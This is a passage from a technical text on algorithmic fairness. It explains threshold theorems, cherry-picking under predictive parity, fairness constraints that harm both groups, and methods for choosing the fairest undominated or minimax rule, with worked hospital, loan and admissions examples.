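A high selection rate helps a group only if its members benefit from being selected. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a new drug that cures a cancer but causes serious side effects in some patients. They value the following year at 0 for a cured patient without side effects, −0.4 for an untreated patient and −0.8 for a treated patient with side effects. The drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above one half. The hospital uses the same cut-off because both treatments are expensive. Patients from a minority group suffer side effects much more often because the clinical trials were unrepresentative, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. To equalise the shares, it would have to treat minority patients whom the drug harms on average, or refuse majority patients whom it would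 help.

Wilms and Heitz therefore use two tables of values, one for the decision-maker and one for the person. Their main numerical example could describe a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and harms those who do not, where the success probability *p* is the chance that the patient has the disease.

| Decision and outcome | Worth to the hospital | Worth to the patient |
|---|---|---|
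| No treatment, patient healthy | 0 | 0 |
| No treatment, patient ill | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment, patient healthy | −0.5 | −1 |
| Treatment, patient ill | 1 | 1 |

The theory's only condition on the hospital's values is that, for each outcome, the right decision is worth more than the wrong one. The patient's values can be anything and can differ between groups. The table's values make treating a patient worth *f(p)* = 1.5*p* − 0.5 to the hospital and *g(p)* = 2*p* − 1 to the patient. On average, the hospital gains when *p* is above one third, but the patient gains only when *p* is above one half.

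The fairness score can be any function of the groups' average benefits, such as the gap between groups, the average of the worst-off group or a priority-weighted sum. Each average can cover all members of a group or only those with a given outcome or decision. Familiar measures are special cases of these averages. If a yes is worth 1 to everybody and a no is worth 0, the average over the whole group is the selection rate, and the average over people with the good outcome is the true positive rate. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad outcome 0, whatever the decision, the average over people who get a yes is the positive predictive value.

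By the theorem, for any score of this kind, every undominated rule sets a threshold on *p* for each group, accepting either the people above it or the people below it. The search covers all decision rules, including those that use group membership, so no method of training or adjusting a classifier on the same features can reach a point beyond this frontier.

### The exchange argument

The proof starts with a single group and holds its average benefit fixed. If the group's decision rule is not a threshold rule, one can change the decisions for two kinds of people so that the group's average benefit stays the same and the decision-maker gains.

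In the simplest case, a yes benefits everyone who receives it, as the selection rate assumes. The ratio *f(p)*/*g(p)*, the decision-maker's gain for each unit of benefit to the person, then rises with *p*. The exchange works much as in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' proof for bail, moving yeses from people with lower *p* to people with higher *p* until the rule is a lower-bound threshold.

The hospital example is harder because treatment harms some patients.

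| Chance of disease | Worth of treatment to the hospital | Worth of treatment to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.2 |

Treating one patient at 0.4 and another at 0.6 leaves the group's total benefit unchanged and gives the hospital 0.5. The hospital should keep adding such pairs until it runs out of patients on one side of 0.5. The best rule therefore treats everyone on one side of 0.5 and perhaps some patients on the other.

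In that second arrangement, the hospital has to choose which patients above 0.5 to refuse. Refusing one patient at 0.9 lowers the group's benefit by 0.8, and the hospital loses 0.85. Refusing two patients at 0.7 lowers the benefit by the same amount, but the hospital loses 1.10. The hospital therefore does best by refusing the patients with the highest values first, which results in an upper-bound threshold.

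To extend this to several groups, suppose a rule on the frontier does not use a threshold in one of them. Replacing its decisions in that group with those of the threshold rule that gives the same average benefit raises the decision-maker's utility. The fairness score stays the same because it depends only on the groups' average benefits. The original rule was therefore dominated and cannot have been on the frontier.

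When both tables have the same break-even point, the argument no longer shows that only threshold rules are optimal. For example, if borrowers gain and lose exactly as much as the lender does, the exchanges change nothing, so a threshold rule ties with other kinds of rules for best. As in the older threshold theorems, the decision-maker may also have to draw lots among people with the same success probability.

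### Where the frontier turns upside down

Suppose a group has ten patients at each of the four levels in the table above. Without a fairness goal, the hospital treats all 40, which is worth 19 to the hospital and 12 to the patients. Now suppose an equally large second group cannot reach a total benefit above 4, and the hospital wants no gap between the groups. To bring the first group down to 4, the hospital loses least by refusing the ten patients at 0.9, who are the most likely to be ill, and treating the other 30, ten of whom will probably be harmed. This leaves the hospital with 10.5.

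Wilms and Heitz find the same pattern in a larger simulation. They use two equally large groups with known distributions of success probability, averaging 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. They try 1,000 cut-offs per group, each as a lower and an upper bound, which gives four million combinations. When fairness is measured by the gap in selection rates, lower-bound thresholds make up the whole frontier. When it is measured by the gap in average benefit from the treatment table, they make up the frontier only down to a gap of 0.18. At that point the hospital treats everyone in group 1 and only those above 0.42 in group 0. To narrow the gap further, it begins to refuse the patients in group 1 who are most likely to succeed. At a gap of zero, refusing them gives the hospital considerably more utility than the best pair of lower-bound thresholds.

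The result depends on using equality as the standard. If the hospital were scored on the average benefit of the worst-off group, refusing the strongest patients in the better-off group would not improve its score, so it would have no reason to refuse them.

Wilms and Heitz use this to criticise earlier frontier methods that tried only lower-bound cut-offs, because a wider search can improve on the trade-offs those methods identify as the best available. The criticism is sound as a point about optimisation, but it doesn't show that anyone should want the extra rules.

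### A trained classifier that found group cut-offs by itself

Most methods for mapping a frontier train classifiers rather than derive the form of the best rule. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, use a stochastic multi-gradient method. At each step it draws random batches of records, estimates which change in the parameters would reduce the prediction loss and which would reduce unfairness, and moves in a direction that combines the two. It measures unfairness by the square of Zafar's covariance between a person's score and their group. The method starts with five random classifiers and does several short runs from each, which end at different classifiers because the batches are random. It then discards the dominated classifiers and repeats the process from the rest, until it has 1,500 undominated classifiers or reaches a limit on the number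 of steps.

Liu and Vicente compared the multi-gradient method with Zafar's constrained method, which they ran at many evenly spaced slacks. Their data included Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Between 70% and 80% of the constrained method's classifiers were dominated. An exact solver would not return dominated classifiers, apart from ties, so this probably reflects numerical error. The constrained method's remaining classifiers were slightly better placed, but the multi-gradient method covered the frontier more evenly and took less computing time per classifier. On the Adult data, the multi-gradient method almost removed the gap in selection rates between men and women for a loss of about 1.5% in accuracy.

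Wilms and Heitz then compared this method with their own frontier on the same data. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people, without sex as a feature, to estimate success probabilities. On the other 40,222 people, they tried every combination of 100 cut-offs for men and 100 for women and kept the undominated pairs. All the cut-offs were lower bounds, because the fairness score was the gap in selection rates. Their frontier clearly dominated the multi-gradient method's.

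Wilms and Heitz's cut-offs use sex and Liu and Vicente's classifiers do not, but this cannot explain the whole difference. At the most accurate point, the best rule is a cut-off of one half for both sexes, and the multi-gradient method was less accurate there too. It accepted some people just below the cut-off and refused some just above it. This may be partly because Wilms and Heitz sorted people by the logistic regression's estimates and not by the classifier's own score. They also chose their cut-offs on the same people they used to report the results, which gives their method a small advantage.

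At a gap of 0.05, the multi-gradient classifier behaved as if it had a lower cut-off for women and a higher one for men, even though it could not use sex as a feature when making decisions. Other features, such as marital status and occupation, carry enough information about sex for a classifier to treat the groups differently, as Menon and Williamson's result on unobserved groups would predict. Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal but expect other methods that look for undominated rules to do the same. If so, where the law forbids openly different cut-offs, lawmakers or courts must decide whether to allow a trained model that has much the same effect.

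The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which needs two. A frontier found by training classifiers can handle several scores. Liu and Vicente found no conflict in the Adult data between reducing the gap by sex and reducing the gap by race. On the COMPAS records they combined the selection gap with the gap in error rates among people who did not reoffend. Their most accurate classifier wrongly marked 35% of black defendants who did not reoffend as future offenders, against 17.5% of white ones. When the covariance they used as a stand-in for the error gap was zero, the figures were still 28% and 23%.

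The theorem also assumes that success probabilities are known and that everyone in a group has the same table of values. The theory cannot yet represent cases where a loan may ruin one defaulter and barely affect another in the same group.

### Cherry-picking

Fairness researchers have long warned that someone could satisfy a group measure by cherry-picking, or deliberately choosing weak candidates from the disadvantaged group. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) say that a rule cherry-picks if it can accept one person while refusing another from the same group who has a higher success probability. Their example is a college that has to equalise the success rates of the men and women it admits.

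Suppose the college has admitted 100 women, 90% of whom will graduate, and that 60% of the men it admits will graduate. To satisfy predictive parity without changing its decisions about men, it has to bring the women's rate down to 60% by admitting more women. If the extra women each have a 5% chance of graduating, about 55 of them are enough, because (90 + 2.75)/155 is close to 0.6. If they each have a 50% chance, the college needs 300, because (90 + 150)/400 = 0.6. Both policies satisfy predictive parity, but the 55 women admitted under the first gain very little, and about 52 of them will drop out, which could reinforce the belief that women are weaker students.

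If a graduate is worth 1 to the college and each place costs *c*, an optimiser chooses the 55 when *c* is high enough.

| Cost of a place | Loss from adding 55 women at 5% | Loss from adding 300 women at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 60 |

The preference changes at a cost of 0.6, the men's success rate. Above that level, the cost of the average admitted student exceeds the benefit, so the college wants to reach parity with as few extra students as possible, which means admitting very weak ones. An optimiser that maximises accuracy, which corresponds to a cost of 0.5, would choose the 300. Favier and Calders note that when the cost exceeds the men's rate, a college free to withdraw its offers would do best, on this measure, to admit no women. Admitting the 55 is better only if the college keeps its original offers or uses another measure of performance.

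Cherry-picking can also be optimal when places cost little. Suppose the only female applicants are 100 with a 90% chance of success and 100 with a 50% chance. Admitting all of them gives a success rate of 70%, and any lower-bound cut-off gives at least that, so the college can reach 60% only by refusing strong applicants. If each place costs 0.5, each woman admitted at a 60% success rate adds 0.1 on average, so the college admits as many as it can at that rate, which is all 100 weaker women and 33 of the stronger ones.

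### Predictive parity and upper-bound thresholds

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz proved the general form of this result in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They first fix the predictive value that both groups must have. This also fixes the average utility per accepted person, so the total utility depends only on how many people the decision-maker accepts. If that average is positive, the best rule accepts as many people as it can without changing the predictive value.

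The best way to reach a required predictive value depends on the group's base rate, which is the predictive value of accepting everyone in the group. If the required value is higher than the base rate, the decision-maker can accept the most people by leaving out those with the lowest scores. If it is lower, leaving out those with the highest scores keeps the most people, so the best rule is an upper-bound threshold. The decision-maker then compares all the predictive values the groups could share and chooses the most profitable.

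In the simulations, a lender gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness constraint it lends to anyone whose probability of repayment is above 0.30. The table shows two populations that differ only in the size of the advantaged group.

| Population | Group | Base rate | Predictive value with one cut-off | Who gets a loan under predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
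| Equal group sizes | Disadvantaged | 0.39 | 0.51 | Above 0.44 |
| Equal group sizes | Advantaged | 0.60 | 0.63 | Above 0.08 |
| Advantaged group a tenth as large | Disadvantaged | 0.39 | 0.51 | Above 0.37 |
| Advantaged group a tenth as large | Advantaged | 0.60 | 0.63 | Below 0.84 |

With groups of equal size, the common predictive value is 0.60. When the advantaged group is small, changing decisions in the large group costs the lender more, and the common value falls to 0.56. This is below the small group's base rate, so the lender refuses that group's safest borrowers and lends to its riskiest.

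Predictive parity can hurt the group it appears to protect even without an upper-bound threshold. In both populations, it raises the disadvantaged group's cut-off. The same happens in the loan example, where predictive values are 0.81 in A and 0.72 in B. To equalise them with the least loss of utility, the lender keeps its 70 loans in A and cuts B's from 50 to 28, which leaves a utility of 61.6. Refusing 22 people in B's middle band raises B's predictive value to 0.81.

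Baumann, Hannák and Heitz also applied the theory to ProPublica's COMPAS records, with detention as the positive decision. They treated releasing a future offender as ten times as bad as detaining someone harmless. Without a constraint, the best rule was a single cut-off of 0.15. Under predictive parity, the cut-off rose to 0.27 for white defendants and fell to 0.05 for non-white defendants, so the court would detain almost all non-white defendants. They add that if the non-white group had been much smaller, the best rule under predictive parity would have released its most dangerous members.

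Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) proved in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that if performance differs only moderately between groups, every optimal rule under predictive parity uses an ordinary cut-off for each group. If performance differs widely, the optimal rule can be unfair within a group. A stricter standard also requires the people refused to have equal success rates across groups. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz show that the optimal rule under this standard prefers some weaker candidates to stronger ones in every group except one.

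### When no optimal rule avoids it

Favier and Calders ask which measures guarantee at least one optimal rule without cherry-picking. Within a group, a rule can make fewer mistakes by accepting more people who would succeed or by refusing more people who would fail. The guarantee holds if these two improvements never both raise the measure. The selection rate passes because the first improvement raises it and the second lowers it. True and false positive rates pass because each depends on only one of the two. For these measures, the guarantee holds under any performance metric that rewards fewer mistakes, which extends the results of Corbett-Davies and colleagues and of Menon and Williamson beyond their particular utility functions.

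Predictive value fails the test because it rises with both kinds of improvement. For measures like this that also measure quality, Favier and Calders prove that one can divide a population into two groups and choose a performance measure so that every optimal rule cherry-picks. The proof uses a small minority whose outcomes are harder to predict than the majority's. The majority is so large that the optimiser does not change its decisions, and the fairness term has so much weight that the minority's value must match the majority's. A rule can achieve this match by making deliberate mistakes in the minority, and the proof constructs a performance measure that ranks this rule above every other rule that achieves it.

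Both the groups and the performance measure are tailor-made, so the theorem shows only that cherry-picking can be unavoidable. Favier and Calders expect this to happen fairly often, because data about marginalised groups tend to be poorer, but they leave its frequency in practice to further research.

Equalized odds can lead to cherry-picking, as Favier and Calders define it, without a specially constructed example. In the loan example, the lender's cheapest way to satisfy equalized odds refuses 14 people in A's middle band while accepting two or three in the bottom band.

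### Restricting the search to lower-bound cut-offs

Mapping the frontier does not remove cherry-picking. A fairness score built from group averages depends only on those averages, and an upper-bound rule that reaches a given score with the least loss of utility is undominated. The frontier method of Wilms and Heitz is more likely to find such rules than a constrained method that considers only lower-bound cut-offs. But the decision-maker can see on the frontier where upper-bound rules begin. If the switch occurs at a gap of 0.18, for example, a hospital can decide to stop there.

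Allowing only lower-bound thresholds ensures that nobody loses out to a weaker member of their own group, but it can greatly reduce utility. In the example with 40 patients, the upper-bound rule closed the gap by treating 30 people, for a hospital utility of 10.5. The only lower-bound rule with the same total benefit treats five of the ten strongest patients and nobody else, for a utility of 4.25.

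The loan example gives a similar result for equalized odds. When the lender may use lotteries only among people exactly at the cut-off, it can equalize the two groups' error rates only by lending to nobody, lending to everyone, or operating at the one point where the groups' ROC curves cross.

| Rule under equalized odds | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest rule of any kind | about 59 | 50 | about 61.7 |
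| Best rule with lower-bound cut-offs | about 34 | about 27 | about 44.9 |

The restriction reduces the lender's utility by more than a quarter and reduces lending to both groups. It is meant to keep the 14 people in A's middle band from being passed over for two or three people in the bottom band, but those 14 get no loans under the restricted rule either, because it lends to nobody in A below the top band.

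Sometimes no lower-bound rule fits. The college with only 200 female applicants cannot bring the women's success rate below 70% with an ordinary cut-off, so it would have to raise the men's rate by admitting fewer men.

Requiring lower-bound cut-offs does the least harm when the decision-maker also gives up exact parity or chooses a different score. With selection rates it does no harm, because the best rules already use such cut-offs. In the hospital simulation it does no harm for gaps of 0.18 or more.

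Favier and Calders instead recommend that practitioners first build scores that are as accurate and well calibrated as possible, and only then set cut-offs, as an open policy choice about bias or affirmative action. They warn that a model trained to satisfy a fairness measure may already rank weaker candidates above stronger ones. A lower-bound cut-off on that model's scores would look like selection by merit but would still cherry-pick, so restricting decisions to lower-bound cut-offs works only when the scores are accurate success probabilities.

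## When a fairness constraint leaves both groups worse off

So far, the main drawback of a fairness constraint has been that it lowers the decision-maker's utility. The constraint can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. This harm is visible on the group-welfare frontier, where the two objectives are group A's welfare and group B's welfare.

### One hundred loans

Without a cap on lending, the lender's original rule was the best possible for both groups, so the frontier was a single point. Suppose the lender now has money for only 100 loans. As before, a loan's average value to the borrower is 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 in the top band, 0.2 in the middle band and −0.6 in the bottom band.

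The lender first lends to the 70 people in the top band, and these loans are worth 40 to A and 16 to B. The other 30 loans go to the middle band, where A has 20 people and B has 30. The totals are 44 for A and 18 for B if the lender serves A's middle band first, and 40 for A and 22 for B if it serves B's first. The frontier is the straight line between these two points, along which B gains as much as A loses.

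B's welfare cannot exceed 22 under any rule, because only 50 of its members gain from a loan on average. A lender that insists on equal welfare must therefore lower A's welfare to 22.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's middle band first | 70 | 30 | 44 | 18 |
| Equal opportunity | about 53 | about 47 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| B's middle band first | 50 | 50 | 40 | 22 |
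| Equal welfare | 27.5 | 50 | 22 | 22 |

Compared with serving B's middle band first, equal welfare lowers A's total by 18 and doesn't raise B's. The lender refuses 22 or 23 of A's safest applicants and leaves that many loans unused. It could instead make all 100 loans by replacing about 13 of A's safest borrowers with people from A's bottom band, most of whom would default. Each group's total would still be 22.

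Demographic parity and equal opportunity do no such harm here. Serving B's middle band first gives each group 50 loans, which satisfies demographic parity. Without the cap, the same rule withheld 20 loans that A could have had without making anyone worse off. Under the cap, those 20 loans would come out of B's share, so the rule is on the frontier. Equal opportunity holds at another point on the frontier, where A gets about three of the 30 middle-band loans. Whether a parity constraint does harm therefore depends on the standard and on how scarce the loans are.

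Total welfare is 62 everywhere on this frontier. All these rules would count as equivalent on the frontier that Rolf and colleagues study, which is between profit and total welfare. Separate totals for each group are needed to see who gets the last 30 loans.

### Tightening a constraint until everybody loses

In the table, requiring equal welfare hurts one group and leaves the other unchanged, but a constraint can also make both groups worse off. This cannot happen when the constraint is demographic parity, welfare is the share of people approved, and the lender may set a separate cut-off for each group. Tightening the constraint then raises A's cut-off and lowers B's, so no one in B loses a loan.

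That protection disappears when the lender must use one cut-off for everybody. Suppose a default costs the lender 2 instead of 1, and lending is uncapped. A loan is then worth 0.7 to the lender in the top band, −0.2 in the middle band and −1.4 in the bottom band. The best rule at each level of slack is as follows.

| Slack in selection rates | Best rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's utility |
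|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | Top band | 50 | 20 | 49 |
| 0.20 | Top two bands | 70 | 50 | 39 |
| 0.10 | Top two bands or nobody, by coin toss | 35 | 25 | 19.5 |
| 0 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate pressure to narrow the gap between the groups helps both, because the lender's cheapest way to narrow it is to approve the middle band. Further pressure hurts both, because the only single cut-offs that close the gap completely are those that approve everyone or nobody, and approving nobody costs the lender less.

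Hu and Chen found similar reversals in a trained classifier. They used a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate people with good and bad outcomes by a wide margin, with a penalty for anyone inside the margin or on the wrong side. They added the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, with slack ε, and tracked how each person's position changed with ε.

As ε shrinks and the fairness constraint tightens, the classifier's parameters change in straight-line segments, and over short stretches nobody's decision changes. Tightening the constraint within such a stretch increases the training loss without affecting either group. At other points, one person loses a positive decision and nobody gains one, so the stricter classifier is worse for that person's group and for the decision-maker, and no better for the other group. Hu and Chen conclude that a decision-maker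 who always prefers the stricter classifier violates the Pareto principle, the rule that one should not choose an option when everyone prefers an available alternative.

They also ran the analysis on the American census records used to predict income, with men and women as the groups. The constraint has no effect once ε exceeds about 0.175. Below that, the welfare curves rise and fall irregularly, and some looser classifiers dominate stricter ones.

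Their argument loosely assumes that decisions change when a person enters or leaves the margin, but someone can be inside the margin and still on the right side of the boundary. The conclusion still holds because, with finitely many people, decisions can only change at scattered values of ε, and seldom for two people at once. A more serious limit is that the theorem requires only one person to lose a positive decision, so it doesn't show how much welfare is at stake, though the single cut-off example shows that it can be all of it.

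Hu and Chen also infer how much each person's welfare counts in a set of decisions. They show that any set of decisions is optimal for a planner who maximises some weighted sum of everybody's welfare on a fixed budget. In the example with 100 loans, serving B's middle band first is best for a planner who gives B's members slightly more weight than A's. The planner would have to give each of A's safest applicants at most a quarter of the weight of a middle-band applicant in B, and have a budget of 77.5 loans instead of 100, to equalise welfare by refusing A's safest applicants.

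### Admissions policies that every evaluator would reject

People disagree about such weights. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* asks whether some fair policies would be rejected whatever the weights. Its example is a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. An evaluator values each admitted student at

probability of graduating if admitted + λ if the student belongs to the target group,

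where the target group is one that higher education has historically under-represented. An evaluator with λ = 0 cares only about graduates. One with λ = 1/4 would give up one expected graduate to admit four more students from the target group.

The general theorem covers any set of evaluators who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how applicants rank within each group, however much they disagree about comparisons between groups. Every undominated policy then has one cut-off per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, the only remaining choice is how many places go to each group.

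Causal definitions of fairness compare what happens to people with what would have happened under a different decision or group membership. They impose more conditions than the college can generally meet by choosing how to divide its places between the groups. *Counterfactual equalized odds*, for example, requires the college to admit the same share of each group's applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group's applicants who would not. Equalising the first pair of shares fixes how the places are divided, so the second pair can match only by coincidence.

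The example with 100 loans shows how this happens under ordinary equalized odds. Only one division of the 30 middle-band loans gives both groups the same true positive rate, 0.74. At that division, the false positive rates are 0.17 in A and 0.24 in B, so a lender that wants to equalise both rates must choose a rule off the frontier.

The theorem states that, for almost every population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly dominated, meaning that some other policy within the budget is better according to every evaluator. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a small random change to the population would remove them. The proof also assumes that the applicants' values are spread smoothly, without clumps. The same result holds for most of the other causal definitions in the paper and for ordinary equalized odds.

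In a simulation of 100,000 hypothetical college applicants, members of the target group had fewer educational opportunities, so on average they were less prepared and scored lower on the admissions test. The college saw only race and test score. For each causal definition of fairness, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfied it for an evaluator with λ = 1/4. Each time, another policy would have admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates.

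Two of the definitions, *counterfactual fairness* and a path-specific version of it, forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. The path-specific version applies this requirement only to certain causal routes, such as the effect of race on test scores through educational opportunity.

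Counterfactual fairness can force a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. It requires each applicant's chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if everyone in the other group has that same chance. Their chances must in turn equal the average over the applicant's own group, so everyone in that group must have the highest chance too. The argument assumes that an applicant could have had any score as a member of the other group. If race shifted everybody's score by exactly ten points, cut-offs ten points apart would satisfy the definition without a lottery.

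*Counterfactual predictive parity* requires rejected applicants in each group to have equal graduation prospects. This constraint is less demanding, and a policy that meets it can be undominated. In the college example, however, such a policy is also dominated, because the target group has the lower average graduation rate.

The theorem does not establish how large the loss is. A lottery loses a great deal in the simulation, but a policy also counts as dominated if another is only slightly better. The better policies usually set a different cut-off for each racial group, which the law may forbid. The theorem also does not cover people who care about how decisions are made as well as about graduates and diversity, so whether they could reasonably accept a dominated policy remains a moral question.

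### Choosing the fairest undominated rule

Viviano and Bradic select the fairest rule on the group-welfare frontier. They had welfare and health programmes in mind, and they take their motto, "first do no harm", from medicine.

Let π(*x*, *s*) be the probability that a person with features *x* in group *s* gets a place on a programme. The welfare of group *s* is the average gain its members get from the programme,

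*W<sub>s</sub>*(π) = average over group *s* of π × (outcome with the programme − outcome without it).

The available rules form a set Π, which already reflects the budget and the law. For any weight α between 0 and 1, let *W̄*(α) be the highest value of α*W*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − α)*W*<sub>0</sub> that any rule in Π can reach. The problem is then

minimise unfairness(π) over Π, subject to α*W*<sub>1</sub>(π) + (1 − α)*W*<sub>0</sub>(π) ≥ *W̄*(α) for some α.

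The words "for some α" matter most because they allow any weighting of the two groups. The fairness measure determines which weighting the programme ends up with, whereas a government that maximises a weighted sum has to announce in advance how much each group counts.

Constrained maximisation instead maximises total welfare, weighting each group by its population share, among rules with unfairness of at most κ. In the example with 100 loans, if unfairness is the welfare gap and κ = 0, it gives each group a welfare of 22. Viviano and Bradic's method gives 40 and 22, the point on the frontier with the smallest gap. A lender could get the same rule from constrained maximisation by setting κ to 18, but would need to know the frontier to choose that number. If unfairness is the gap in selection rates, both methods give 40 and 22.

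Viviano and Bradic prove that their rule is at least as fair as every other undominated rule, and that the constrained rule never dominates it. The constrained rule can have a better fairness score, as it does in the example, but then another rule dominates it. Where the law requires a fairness constraint, Viviano and Bradic build it into Π and look for the fairest undominated rule among those that comply.

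Viviano and Bradic derive their method from a policymaker who always prefers a dominating rule to a dominated one and ranks all other pairs by fairness. They assume that these preferences are transitive, but the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose rule X gives the groups 10 and 4 with unfairness 0.3, rule Y gives 9 and 3 with unfairness 0.1, and rule Z gives 5 and 8 with unfairness 0.2. The policymaker prefers X to Y because X dominates Y, Y to Z because Y is fairer, and Z to X because Z is fairer. The two-step procedure avoids the cycle by discarding Y before comparing fairness, and it picks Z. It therefore ignores the fairness of dominated rules, which someone who cares about fairness for its own sake would not accept.

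Bian and colleagues object that describing the Pareto frontier by weighted sums can miss undominated rules when the frontier is not convex. Viviano and Bradic's main application is open to this objection because it uses deterministic rules, and they report that allowing lotteries there enlarged the set of undominated rules.

### Estimating the fairest undominated rule

In practice nobody knows how much each person would gain from a programme. Viviano and Bradic estimate it from an experiment, or from past data in which the features explain who got a place.

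1. For each person, they estimate the gain with a doubly robust score. It combines a model of outcomes with a model of who received a place, and it remains valid in large samples if either model is right.
2. They choose about √*n* evenly spaced weights α, where *n* is the number of people in the data, and find the highest weighted welfare that any rule reaches at each weight.
3. They search for the rule with the lowest estimated unfairness, among rules that come within a small tolerance of the maximum for at least one of the weights.

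The last step is a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each person and group indicates whether the rule would give that person a place, and one for each weight α indicates whether the rule reaches the maximum at that weight. At least one of the α variables must equal 1. Standard software can solve such problems, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the data.

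For several measures of unfairness, including the gap in selection rates and the gap in welfare, the estimated rule comes close to the best one. With probability at least 1 − 2γ, its unfairness exceeds the lowest on the true frontier by at most

*c* × (√(*v*/*n*) + √(log(2/γ)/*n*)),

where *v* measures how flexible the rules are and *c* is a constant. Four times as much data halves the bound. For the gap in selection rates, no method that leaves group membership out of the rule can improve on this rate in general. The tolerance in the last step keeps the truly undominated rules in the search despite estimation error, but it also lets in rules that are slightly dominated.

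### The student entrepreneurs

Viviano and Bradic tried the method on 335 undergraduates in North America who were finalists for an entrepreneurship training programme. About 53% had received a place, and 26% were women. The outcome was whether a student worked in a startup after the programme. Each rule selected students using a linear score with a cut-off and could select at most 150. One specification used time to graduation, entrepreneurial experience, region, major and school rank. The other used the interviewer's score and school rank.

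The table gives the estimated welfare of women and men in each specification. The first three rules maximise total welfare, with more restrictions in each row. The last rule is the fairest undominated rule when unfairness is measured as the absolute gap in selection rates.

| Rule | Women, student record | Men, student record | Women, interview score | Men, interview score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
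| Gender allowed as an input | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.351 | 0.235 |
| Gender not allowed | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Gender not allowed, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Fairest undominated rule | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.351 | 0.235 |

With the student record, the fairness-constrained rule is worse for both women and men than the unrestricted one. Viviano and Bradic take this as evidence that fairness constraints can harm both groups. With the interview score, men do slightly better under the constraint, so neither rule dominates.

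The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the constrained rule must both ignore gender and benefit women at least as much as men. The second row separates the effects of these two restrictions. Among rules that ignore gender, adding the fairness constraint raises women's welfare from 0.288 to 0.331 and lowers men's from 0.285 to 0.265, an ordinary transfer from men to women. Women do worse than under the unrestricted rule because the constrained rule may not use gender. The unrestricted rule's advantage is also small, about four of roughly 87 women and two of roughly 248 men, and the researchers assessed the rules on the same students they used to choose them.

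The fairest undominated rule helped women a good deal in the first specification. It implicitly gave women's welfare a weight of 0.924, compared with 0.266 when groups are weighted by size. In the second specification, it was the same as the unrestricted rule because the frontier contained few distinct rules.

In a simulation modelled on the same data, unfairness was defined as men's selection rate minus women's, with the sign kept, so a rule scored better the more it favoured women. For one type of linear rule with 600 simulated students, the method selected women at a rate 62 percentage points above men's. Men's welfare was 12.0 and women's 9.4, compared with 14.6 and 9.3 when welfare was maximised under a limit on the difference between the groups' gains. Neither result dominates the other, but the method gave women only 0.1 more and men 2.6 less. Staying on the Pareto frontier rules out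 harming one group when no one benefits, but it still allows a large loss to one group for a tiny gain to the other. The method also permits using the absolute gap, which would treat the groups symmetrically.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A decision-maker can also choose from the group frontier by making the worst-off group as well off as possible, which requires no separate measure of unfairness. In the example with 100 loans, this again gives 40 and 22. When researchers measure a group's position by its average loss, they call this approach minimax, because it minimises the maximum group loss.

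In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) look for the undominated classifier whose worst-off group has the smallest loss. They prove that no group does better under an equal-loss classifier than under this minimax classifier. If every group has loss *c* under the equal-loss classifier, the minimax classifier's worst loss is at most *c*, so none of its groups can have a loss above *c*. If the law requires equal losses, a developer can still start from the minimax classifier and raise the better-served groups' losses until all groups match. This leaves no group worse off than any other equal-loss classifier would.

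With two groups, the minimax classifier is also the undominated classifier with the smallest gap, but with three or more groups these can be different classifiers. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30 for three groups and another has 0.21, 0.20 and 0.31. The second has the smaller gap (0.11 versus 0.20), but the first has the lower loss for its worst-off group (0.30 versus 0.31).

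For two common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, Martinez and colleagues give a formula for every undominated classifier, assuming unlimited data and a completely flexible model. At features *x*, the classifier predicts an average of the groups' success probabilities, with each group weighted by its importance and by how common *x* is in it. Suppose applicants with certain features repay with probability 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and the features are equally common in both. With equal weights the classifier predicts 0.7, and with three-quarters of the weight on B it predicts 0.65. Each group's loss is the loss it would have with its own best classifier, plus a penalty for the distance between the group's success probability and the classifier's prediction.

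The formula shows that a single classifier is best for every group if group membership adds no information about the outcome once the features are known, or if the features reveal the group. The groups' losses may still differ, because outcomes can be harder to predict in one group than in another. The only ways to close that gap are to collect better features or to make the group with the lower loss worse off.

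The minimax classifier corresponds to some set of group weights, which Martinez and colleagues find with a search they call APStar.

1. Train a classifier to minimise the weighted sum of group losses.
2. Find the groups whose loss is at least as high as the best worst-group loss so far.
3. Shift weight towards those groups and train again.
4. If the worst-group loss has fallen, keep the new classifier. If not, take a smaller step next time. Repeat until the result stops improving.

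They tested it on clinical notes from an intensive care unit, to predict which patients would die. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, because an ordinary classifier performed poorly on patients who died. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

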